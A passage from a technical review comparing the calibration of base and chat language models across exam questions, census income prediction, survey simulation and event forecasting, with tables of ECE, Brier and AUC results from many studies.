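On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7, for a total of 15.8. ECE rose for every model, but the total increase was 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase would be 11.8 points. The average Brier score also got worse, from 0.153 to 0.232, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the loss of calibration.

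Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these as scores over all four options, but Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that when 58% of its answers are right. The figures are consistent with scoring only the model's confidence in its leading answer, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. If so, and if the chat models' calibration errors were all overconfidence, the models assigned their answers an average probability of about 95% and were right 73% of the time.

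### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat template might add to overconfidence because it marks an answer as the assistant's own. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a base model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the effect by showing a chat model each of the four options in turn and asking how likely it was to be correct. In one version the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They read the confidence in three ways: as P(True), as a stated percentage, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They also put the questions to the base models in plain text. These are the average ECEs:

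| Model and prompt | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and point out that *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. The bias also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference in confidence was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

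This suggests fixing the problem by copying the model's answer into a user message and asking about it there, which requires no training or access to the base model. In the table, this reduces the chat models' ECE for all three methods, although only the phrases end up better calibrated than the base models' phrases.

However, part of the improvement may come from the design of the test. Three of the four options are always wrong, so any change that lowers confidence in all four reduces ECE. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but on average it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The prompts for percentages and phrases also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

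Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat models' confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. The one clear exception was a group of wrong answers that received close to 0% confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The remedy therefore makes a chat model less overconfident, but there is less evidence that it helps a reader decide which answers to doubt.

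### How to read the base model

In the table above, the base models' stated percentages have an ECE of 0.393, compared with 0.096 for P(True) on the same questions, so a base model's calibration depends heavily on the method used. The chat models' letter probabilities have an ECE of 0.220, though on a different test. Asking a base model to write down a percentage may therefore give a worse-calibrated number than using the chat model's letter probabilities.

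Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared likelihoods and stated probabilities for three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their chat versions. They used MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Averaged over the nine comparisons, the ECEs were:

| Model | Likelihood | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.049 | 0.312 |
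| Chat | 0.132 | 0.247 |

The ECE of likelihoods was higher after post-training in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of stated probabilities was lower in six. The second result seems to contradict Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found stated probabilities much worse after post-training.

Post-training raised the models' stated confidence in both experiments, but the effect on ECE depended on how often the answers were right. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer that the model had chosen, which was usually right. On ARC-Easy, for example, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.2% of the questions correctly. Average stated confidence was 49.2% for the base model and 90.4% for the chat model. The chat model's confidence was closer to its accuracy, and ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. The same rise in confidence makes calibration worse when three quarters of the answers are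 wrong, as in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

Stated probabilities never had a lower ECE than likelihoods in any of the 18 combinations of model and test. These experiments support using the likelihoods a base model assigns to lettered answers, but they don't support asking it for a percentage.

### Which stage does the damage

In 2022, online posts described *mode collapse*, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, for example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Many people at first blamed RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated outputs without reinforcement learning. In a follow-up test with the same prompt, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not collapse to 97. On another prompt for a random number, the base model's answers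 varied least.

The follow-up covered only a few prompts, and OpenAI's interface showed only some of the probabilities. One experienced user also objected that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, a difference that a test of single tokens could miss. The episode showed that supervised fine-tuning may cause mode collapse, but it didn't rule out RLHF as a cause.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the training stages by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, separately on two sets of instructions and responses. A GPT model had generated Alpaca from 175 examples, and volunteers had written OpenAssistant. They then measured calibration on MMLU, ordinary text and names in Wikipedia articles.

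Supervised fine-tuning generally harmed calibration on all three tests, and repeated passes over the data usually increased the harm. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant, even with equal amounts of data. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's responses are less varied, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. Training only a LoRA adapter did much less harm. On MMLU, a single pass over the OpenAssistant data even improved on the base model's calibration.

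They next applied RLHF, using PPO, to the model they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. ECE didn't rise significantly, even after three passes. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because the model was already poorly calibrated before PPO began and because they ran PPO with LoRA to save computation. LoRA had also limited the damage from supervised fine-tuning.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) instead measured two series of models that other groups had released at successive stages of training. The AlpacaFarm series also started from LLaMA-7B, and its confidence on MMLU rose during both supervised fine-tuning and PPO. The confidence of the Zephyr series, which started from Mistral 7B, stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during DPO, in line with the Mistral comparison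 by Nakkiran and colleagues.

| Training run | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Alpaca | LLaMA-7B | ECE rose | PPO with LoRA: no significant change in ECE |
| He and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | LLaMA-7B | Confidence rose | PPO: confidence rose further |
| He and colleagues, Zephyr | Mistral 7B | Confidence unchanged | DPO: confidence rose sharply |

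Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration in both runs that started from LLaMA-7B. Their PPO results differ, which could be due to the use of LoRA or to the measure, because confidence can rise without raising ECE if accuracy also rises. Zephyr shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. None of these runs varied the stage while holding the data and training method fixed, so they don't show how much each stage contributes in general. The effect may also differ for other kinds of model. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning and found no consistent change.

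### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

He and colleagues also asked what fine-tuning changes inside the probability. Before a model can pick option B, it has to start its reply with a letter instead of, say, "Let's think step by step". If $x$ is the question, $y$ the response and $F$ its format, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\,p(F \mid x).$$

If a base model has a 30% chance of starting its answer with a letter and, when it does, a 70% chance of choosing the letter for Jefferson, that letter gets a probability of only 0.21. The model then looks underconfident, even if 70% is the right confidence in Jefferson.

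The experiments are consistent with this. He et al. tested Llama and Llama 2 base models and their chat versions on seven tasks. Without solved examples, the base models gave the answer letters little probability and looked underconfident. With five examples in the prompt, they nearly always started with a letter and were well calibrated. The chat models usually started with a letter even without examples, and were overconfident with or without them. A comparison that uses no examples and doesn't rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one can therefore make a base model look worse calibrated than it is.

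To see which kind of uncertainty matters, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on an artificial task: picking the option that contained a given word. They trained some versions only on the format, by rewarding an opening bracket before the letter, and others on the choice of letter or on both. They then tested all of them on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark. The versions trained only on format stayed about as well calibrated as the base model prompted with solved examples. All the versions trained on the choice of letter became overconfident, and DPO on the choice had the strongest effect.

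Supervised fine-tuning on the choice of letter caused overconfidence even though, like pretraining, it minimizes log loss. This is consistent with the theory in the previous section, because log loss rewards calibration only on the training data. The artificial task always has a clear right answer, so near-certainty is justified there, but the model seems to have carried that confidence over to questions it couldn't answer reliably. This could also explain why some instruction data harm calibration more than others, though He and colleagues didn't test realistic data in this way. They also acknowledge that it's unclear how to separate format from answer in open-ended responses.

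### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Uniform sharpening doesn't fully explain how post-training changes a model's probabilities. If it did, a single temperature would correct them for every task. He et al. found that a temperature of 2.5 worked fairly well for Llama 2 Chat 70B across the seven tasks, but the best temperature varied widely from task to task. A weaker claim may still be true, that chat models are overconfident but tend to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

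In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice question sets. Most were clearly overconfident, but for the ten most accurate models, the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. Plaut and colleagues reached the same conclusions with 15 models in the version they published in 2025.

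The more accurate models also tended to rank their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Falcon 7B, the least accurate, had an average AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.86. But SOLAR 10.7B had an AUROC of only 0.60 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.76, even though both answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

Plaut and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and concluded that more capable chat models won't necessarily be better calibrated. But the correlation was −0.21 across only 14 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve fairly strongly with accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a sharp difference in calibration between two other chat models on questions from the US medical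 licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

A good ranking is useful even when the probabilities are wrong. Under the scoring rule from the previous section, with a penalty of two points for each error, a calibrated model should answer whenever its probability is above two thirds. That cutoff is too low for an overconfident model, but a few questions with known answers are enough to find a better one. Plaut and colleagues used 20 such questions to choose a cutoff, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 out of 100, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

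This method is limited because no cutoff can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have a probability of exactly 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned that probability for 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so for 22.7%. The remaining answers may still be well ranked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-4o's confidence had an AUC of 0.85 on a sample of 5,000 TriviaQA questions.

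Plaut and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results show that chat models retain useful information but not how much post-training removed.

### Asking a chat model how sure it is

Since post-training distorts likelihoods, a chat model's stated probability might be a better guide. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two for five chat models. Most of the companies didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers used semantic confidence instead, based on ten sampled answers to each question. They also varied the request, asking either for one guess with a probability or for four guesses with a probability each. On the science questions in SciQ, the ECEs were:

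| Chat model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess helped three of the models but hurt the two Claude models, while asking for four guesses helped all five. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Having the models reason in writing before answering didn't improve their stated probabilities.

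Better calibration didn't bring better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Tian and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the most confident answers at every possible cutoff. On SciQ, the four-guess method scored lower than sampling on this measure for four of the five models, including Llama 2 Chat (0.648 versus 0.707). Overall accuracy also affects the measure, and the two methods sometimes choose different answers, so differences in confidence may not explain the whole gap.

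Stated probabilities aren't better calibrated than likelihoods for every chat model. Proskurina and colleagues ran three chat models on three tests, and likelihoods were at least as well calibrated in every case. Those models were much smaller than most of those Tian and colleagues used, and the questions listed their options, which makes likelihoods easier to read. It makes sense to ask a large chat model for several guesses with probabilities when it answers open questions, but the likelihood is the better starting point for a small open model choosing among lettered options.

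Neither result shows that a chat model's stated probability is better than its base model's likelihood. Tian and colleagues compared the likelihoods of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF and found that RLHF generally made them worse, but their main tables compare methods only within chat models. Proskurina and colleagues tested both, and the base model's likelihood had a lower ECE than the chat model's stated probability in all nine comparisons, by between 0.5 points (Llama on ARC-Easy) and 45 points (Qwen on CommonsenseQA).

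## Experiments on outcomes that stay uncertain

Rising accuracy on exam questions can hide a model's tendency to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1. Exam questions also can't show whether a base model is right to be unsure, because the model could have known each answer. To test whether a model represents real variation, researchers need cases with identical prompts but different outcomes.

### Predicting income from census data

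Cruz and colleagues built such a test from the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey data. They gave each model descriptions of 160,000 working people, listing each person's age, education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, marital status, place in the household, birthplace, sex and race. The model had to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. In the data, 37% did. The study tested 17 models that were current in 2024: eight base models, their eight chat versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version.

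They used two prompts. One listed two lettered options, and the researchers took the likelihoods of the letters. The other asked for the probability as a number between 0 and 1. They also ran four similar tasks, on whether a person had a job, had moved house in the past year, commuted for more than 20 minutes, or had public health insurance. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on other people from the same survey. Averaged over the eight pairs of models, the results were:

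| Model and prompt | ECE, income | Brier score, income | AUC, income | ECE, all five tasks | AUC, all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, lettered options | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Chat, lettered options | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Base, stated number | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Chat, stated number | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

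With lettered options, the chat model had the higher ECE in 29 of 40 comparisons. On income, however, most of the difference comes from two Gemma chat models, which predicted a high income for everyone. Without the Gemma models, average ECE on income is 0.21 for base models and 0.23 for chat models. Both groups are badly calibrated, but in different ways.

The base models' scores clustered around 50%, while the chat models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Post-training made Llama 3 70B much more confident but no better at telling high earners from low earners. Both versions had an AUC of 0.86 and were right about 70% of the time. The base model's average confidence in the option it favoured was about 63%, which was 7 percentage points below its accuracy, and the chat model's was about 91%, which was 22 points above.

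We can work out roughly how widely the scores should vary. If a forecaster is calibrated and a share $\mu$ of people earn more than $50,000, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{Var}(p),$$

where $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the forecaster's probabilities. With $\mu = 0.37$, a calibrated forecaster as good as the logistic regression would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. XGBoost, a stronger statistical model that Cruz and colleagues also trained, had a Brier score of 0.13, which gives about 0.32. The base version of Mixtral 8x7B had an AUC between those of the two statistical models, so its scores should have had a standard deviation somewhere between 0.23 and 0.32. Cruz and colleagues gave it from two to ten facts about each person, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.06. For the chat version it ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

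Both versions became less confident when they had fewer facts. But a base model's score near 50% is weak evidence that the outcome is a toss-up, because these models gave scores near 50% to almost everyone. Scores averaging 50% are also too high, since only 37% of people earn more than $50,000, and that gap alone produces an ECE of at least 0.13. The base models' average Brier score of 0.23 is no better than a constant forecast of 37% would achieve. They ranked people much better than a constant forecast would, but turning that ranking into usable probabilities requires known outcomes.

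### When a chat model's number is better

Asking for a number helped most chat models. On income, GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and its Brier score fell from 0.24 to 0.16, which is better than the logistic regression's. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Most models had a slightly lower AUC with this prompt, possibly because they repeated the same few numbers and so gave many people the same score.

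Over the five tasks, the chat models' stated probabilities and the base models' likelihoods had nearly the same average AUC, but the stated probabilities had a lower ECE in 26 of 40 comparisons. On the exam questions in the previous section, Proskurina and colleagues found the opposite in all nine of their comparisons. The advantage of base-model likelihoods on exams therefore doesn't carry over to outcomes that stay uncertain, at least for these models and prompts. There is also a theoretical reason to prefer stated probabilities here, since they are answers to a direct question about how likely the outcome is.

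But no model was reliable on every task. GPT-4o mini's stated numbers had an ECE of 0.05 on income and 0.23 on employment. For the chat version of Llama 3 70B, the ECE was 0.25 on income and 0.05 on employment. That model also had an ECE of 0.05 when predicting who had moved house, but its AUC was 0.52, so its numbers were almost useless for telling movers from others. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some data with known outcomes to check a model on their own task.

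A good average can also hide errors about particular groups. With lettered options, the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most other models showed smaller differences.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) applied the same software to 31 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. It tested only chat models, all from 2023 and 2024. With lettered options, the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the poor calibration wasn't limited to census data.

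On many tasks, though, a model's scores were nearly all too high or nearly all too low, instead of too extreme at both ends. For example, a model might rank patients correctly by their risk of a disease but give scores that don't match how common the disease is. Temperature scaling can't correct this. Success on one task also revealed little about success on others. For GPT-4o mini, the choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the rest was between prediction tasks within the same dataset.

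### Odds given in the prompt

Census data give the right probability only as an average over many people, but a prompt can specify it exactly. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a blind draw will be red 50.3% of the time. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned a probability of 99.7% to "red" when completing a sentence about a draw like this.

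They tested eight pairs of base and chat models, and four OpenAI chat models, on three tasks. The first was about drawing marbles or other coloured objects. The second used short stories, such as lightning striking a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The third asked for a whole number drawn from a short range in which every number was equally likely. The researchers measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the right ones, with zero for a perfect match. The averages for the eight pairs are:

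| Task | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Short stories | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Equally likely numbers | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The results for coloured objects don't show that chat models follow the odds better. The base models put only 38% of their probability on the two colours, because a sentence can continue in many other ways, and the distance counts the missing 62% as error. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, a model that split its 38% in exactly the right ratio would still be at a distance of 0.46. The chat models also had instructions to match their probabilities to the numbers, while the base models were given only the sentence.

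The comparison is fairer for equally likely numbers, where the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid answers. On average, a perfect model would have given its most likely number 23%, while the base models gave theirs 28% and the chat models 66%. Post-training did more than sharpen the base models' probabilities. Sharpening would have left the most likely number unchanged, but the base and chat versions of a model had the same most likely number only 48% of the time. However, any model that spreads its probability evenly will do well on this task, and the census results suggest that base models tend to do so even when they shouldn't.

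Irrelevant details of the prompt also affected the chat models. Given 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, GPT-4o mini gave purple a 99.8% probability, apparently because the prompt mentioned purple first. When the prompt mentioned white first, the model usually favoured the colour with more marbles. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option would have beaten all twelve chat models on both coloured objects and short stories.

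*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target distribution than pretrained models on every task, but only about half of the pretrained models' output was valid when the prompt gave no examples. The paper also introduces a post-training method meant to preserve the distribution. This method matched or improved on the pretrained model in 20 of 21 comparisons, so post-training doesn't have to move a model further from the target distribution.

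### Choosing between two versions of a result

A forecaster may only need to know which of two outcomes is more likely. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this kind of choice using BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair came from a 2023 article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and the other was a version in which experts had changed the findings but kept the text coherent. The researchers counted the abstract with the lower *perplexity* as the model's choice, rather than asking the model to pick one. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher average log-probability per token.

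The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the 171 human experts, who averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves among the most knowledgeable about an item reached 66.2%. In six pairs of base and chat models, the base models did better by about three percentage points on average (95% confidence interval two to four points in the published version). Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders this kind of inference.

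The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the articles, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models saw only the sentences with the altered findings, so they must have relied heavily on the background and methods in the rest of the abstract, not only on noticing clumsy edits.

BrainBench measures discrimination between two texts. Luo and colleagues call the models "calibrated", but they mean that a model was right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger. They ranked the differences and didn't convert them into probabilities. Computing probabilities directly from the likelihoods of the two texts could give extreme values. If one 250-token abstract has a perplexity 1% lower than the other, its total likelihood is about 12 times as high, which would correspond to a probability of 92%.

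A scientist planning an experiment also doesn't have two finished abstracts, one of which is known to be real. The right answer on BrainBench is whatever the article reported, which may not replicate. The small advantage of base models is therefore useful for ranking possible findings, but it doesn't give a calibrated probability that a finding is true.

### Simulating survey answers

Much of the work on models from 2025 and 2026 concerns surveys, where a good simulator reproduces the distribution of answers, such as 60% of people agreeing and 40% disagreeing. Early results resembled those from the census. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of survey questions. The errors were 0.173 and 0.206 for the base model and 0.308 and 0.383 for the chat model, which often put most of its probability on a single answer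 letter. After fine-tuning on real survey results, the errors fell to 0.106 and 0.121 for the base model and 0.109 and 0.148 for the chat model. A chat model can thus relearn most of what it needs to represent disagreement if it is trained on suitable data.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A score of 100 means a model reproduces people's answers exactly, and zero means it does no better than giving every option equal probability. The best chat model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Using more computation for reasoning made little difference.

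In 13 model pairs, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed and lowered them where people's answers were almost evenly divided. When Hu and colleagues grouped questions by the amount of disagreement, the correlation between disagreement and the gain from post-training was −0.94. They estimate that post-training lowered scores by 1.74 points by making answers less varied but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably by helping models follow instructions.

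This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because Hu and colleagues read letter probabilities from the base models but asked the chat models for percentages. It also favours base models on divided questions. If people split evenly, a model that gives every option the same probability is exactly right, even if it has no information about their opinions. The base models' low scores suggest that many of their forecasts were close to uniform.

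Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used both methods on both kinds of model. They took 59 questions about economics from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, and three pairs of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. In *emulation*, a model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question as if it were a respondent, and another model sorted them into the survey's four options. In *estimation*, the model stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The researchers did this for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. The table gives the average share of probability that would have to move to match the real answers:

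| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Chat | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The chat models' answers were much too similar to one another, even though the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to increase variety. Asking the same models for percentages removed this problem, and in two of the three pairs the chat model's estimates were better than the base model's. Although the base models did better at emulation, their error of 0.26 was barely lower than the 0.27 that would have come from giving each option 25%.

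The base models did better on a measure that accounts for the order of the options, beating the uniform forecast in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also captured some real differences between groups but shrank them to about 70% of their true size, whereas chat models roughly doubled them. Someone who wants a varied set of simulated respondents therefore has reason to use a base model, but a chat model would usually give better percentages if those are all they need.

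Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger chat model, had an estimation error of only 0.14. Grief-Albert and colleagues couldn't test whether its base model would be even better at emulation, because developers don't release base versions of their most advanced models.

Current chat models are more accurate still, but they are no substitute for a proper survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to get the same average squared error. It tested 16 models, most of which stated percentages directly. On 961 older survey questions, GPT-6 Astra was as accurate as a sample of 21 people, and Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 23. For a question on which people split 60 to 40, a sample of 23 is typically off by about ten percentage points.

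Models may have seen the results of older surveys in training, so Bang and colleagues also used 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models' training had ended. The best model's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 49 respondents, with a typical error of seven percentage points. This was more accurate than on the older surveys, probably because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

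Combining models hardly helped, because they made similar mistakes. On the older questions, all 16 together were only as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between chat models is poor evidence that their percentages are right. Real data helped much more. On a set of weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as informative as 31 respondents, which rose to about 50 when its prompt included the real results for half of the poll's other questions.

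## Forecasting tests on future events

There is very little evidence about how base models perform on events that haven't happened yet. Most studies test only chat models. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, evaluated 14 models, all instruction-tuned. Papers on forecasting also use "base" loosely. Halawi and colleagues use "base GPT-4" to mean a chat model before their own fine-tuning, and several later papers use the word the same way.

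### Base and chat versions on the same questions

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *FOReCAst*, did compare base models with their chat versions on real events. They took questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and used only those from after each model's training cutoff. They read the models' confidence from token probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, the results were:

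| Model | Questions | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | "Brier score", base | "Brier score", chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 188 | 21% | 65% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 145 | 51% | 59% | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The chat versions did better in both pairs, but this is weak evidence. The base version of OLMo 7B answered 21% of yes-or-no questions correctly, far below chance, which suggests that it had trouble with the format or leaned heavily towards one answer.

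The scores in the last two columns aren't ordinary Brier scores either. They compare the model's confidence with a target based on the Metaculus crowd's final forecast. If the crowd gave the actual outcome a probability of $P$, the target is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log_2(2P)}},$$

which is 0.5 when $P$ is 50% and only 0.73 when $P$ is 100%. A model that was certain and right would therefore lose points. Under this formula, an average of 0.82 would also require the crowd to have given the actual outcome about 10% or less on most questions. That is implausible just before a question resolves, so the published scores probably don't follow the published formula.

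The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers combined each model's ten outputs. Changing the method moved LLaMA-7B's score from 0.52 to 0.29, with almost no change in accuracy. That shift is much larger than the difference between the two versions of OLMo 2. The chat versions also scored slightly better on forecasts of quantities, but there were at most 23 such questions per model. Yuan and colleagues warn that the gains may not be statistically robust. Their test doesn't support the idea that base models forecast better, but it is too weak to rule that out.

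### Forecasts read from likelihoods

In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) prompted GPT-4o, a chat model, for the probability of an event. Their forecast is the average of all the numbers it might have written, weighted by the likelihood of each. If GPT-4o gave "70%" a likelihood of 0.6 and "40%" a likelihood of 0.4, the forecast would be 58%. The method doesn't use the likelihood of the event's description.

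In February 2024, Soru and Marshall's system generated 150 possible events on 15 topics, and in October they checked which had happened. On 72 test events, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for news and trends, and Soru and Marshall corrected its probabilities with a statistical model fitted to the other half of the events, so the improvement can't be credited to the likelihoods alone. If about a quarter of the events happened, a constant forecast of 25% would have scored about the same as the system.

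Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, also compared likelihoods with stated probabilities as news arrived. They paired Metaculus questions with news items, 1,613 pairs in all, and checked whether each item moved a model's forecast in the same direction as the crowd's. They tested three small reasoning models and three ordinary instruction-tuned models, which they call "base".

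Neither method was clearly better. Changes in stated probabilities matched the crowd's ("up", "down" or "no change") in 22% to 35% of cases, and changes in likelihoods matched in 21% to 34%. Random guessing would match 33% of the time. When the researchers instead asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd in 49% of cases. The likelihood measure was also crude, because it averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the written answer, and that average partly reflects how sure the model was of its wording. The study scored models against the crowd, not actual outcomes, so it doesn't show which method predicts those outcomes better.

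### Do chat models hedge towards 50%?

In one of Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters, the professional human forecasters sometimes gave probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. A reader suggested that post-training had flattened the models' probabilities and that base models should be better calibrated. The organisers knew of no entrant that had used a base model.

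Halawi and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their system rarely gave low probabilities, and they suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge. Events happened less often than the system forecast when its probability was near 0, and more often when its probability was near 1. These errors show that the system was underconfident. Staying near 50% would not be enough to show that, because a forecaster with little information can do so and still be calibrated.

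However, other features of the system could also explain why it avoided extreme forecasts. It averaged six forecasts, which pulls the result towards the middle whenever they disagree. Halawi and colleagues had also fine-tuned one of its models on forecasts averaged with the crowd's to prevent overconfidence. They had no base model for comparison, so they couldn't test whether safety training was responsible.

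If a system hedges, making its forecasts more extreme should improve them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that multiplies the log-odds of its average forecast by $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. This correction, equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.58, improved the system's Brier score. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to a different set of averaged forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154, so not all AI forecasters hedge.

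Other tests found overconfidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. According to Li, Li and Cong's *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found systematic overconfidence on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and most of the models did worse than a constant forecast.

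Some of these findings may be compatible. Suppose a model gives 30% to events that happen 10% of the time and 90% to events that happen 70% of the time. It appears underconfident about unlikely events and overconfident about likely ones, but both probabilities are 20 points too high. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it moves probabilities above and below 50% in opposite directions. This upward bias doesn't explain the results of Halawi and colleagues, whose system was underconfident at both ends.

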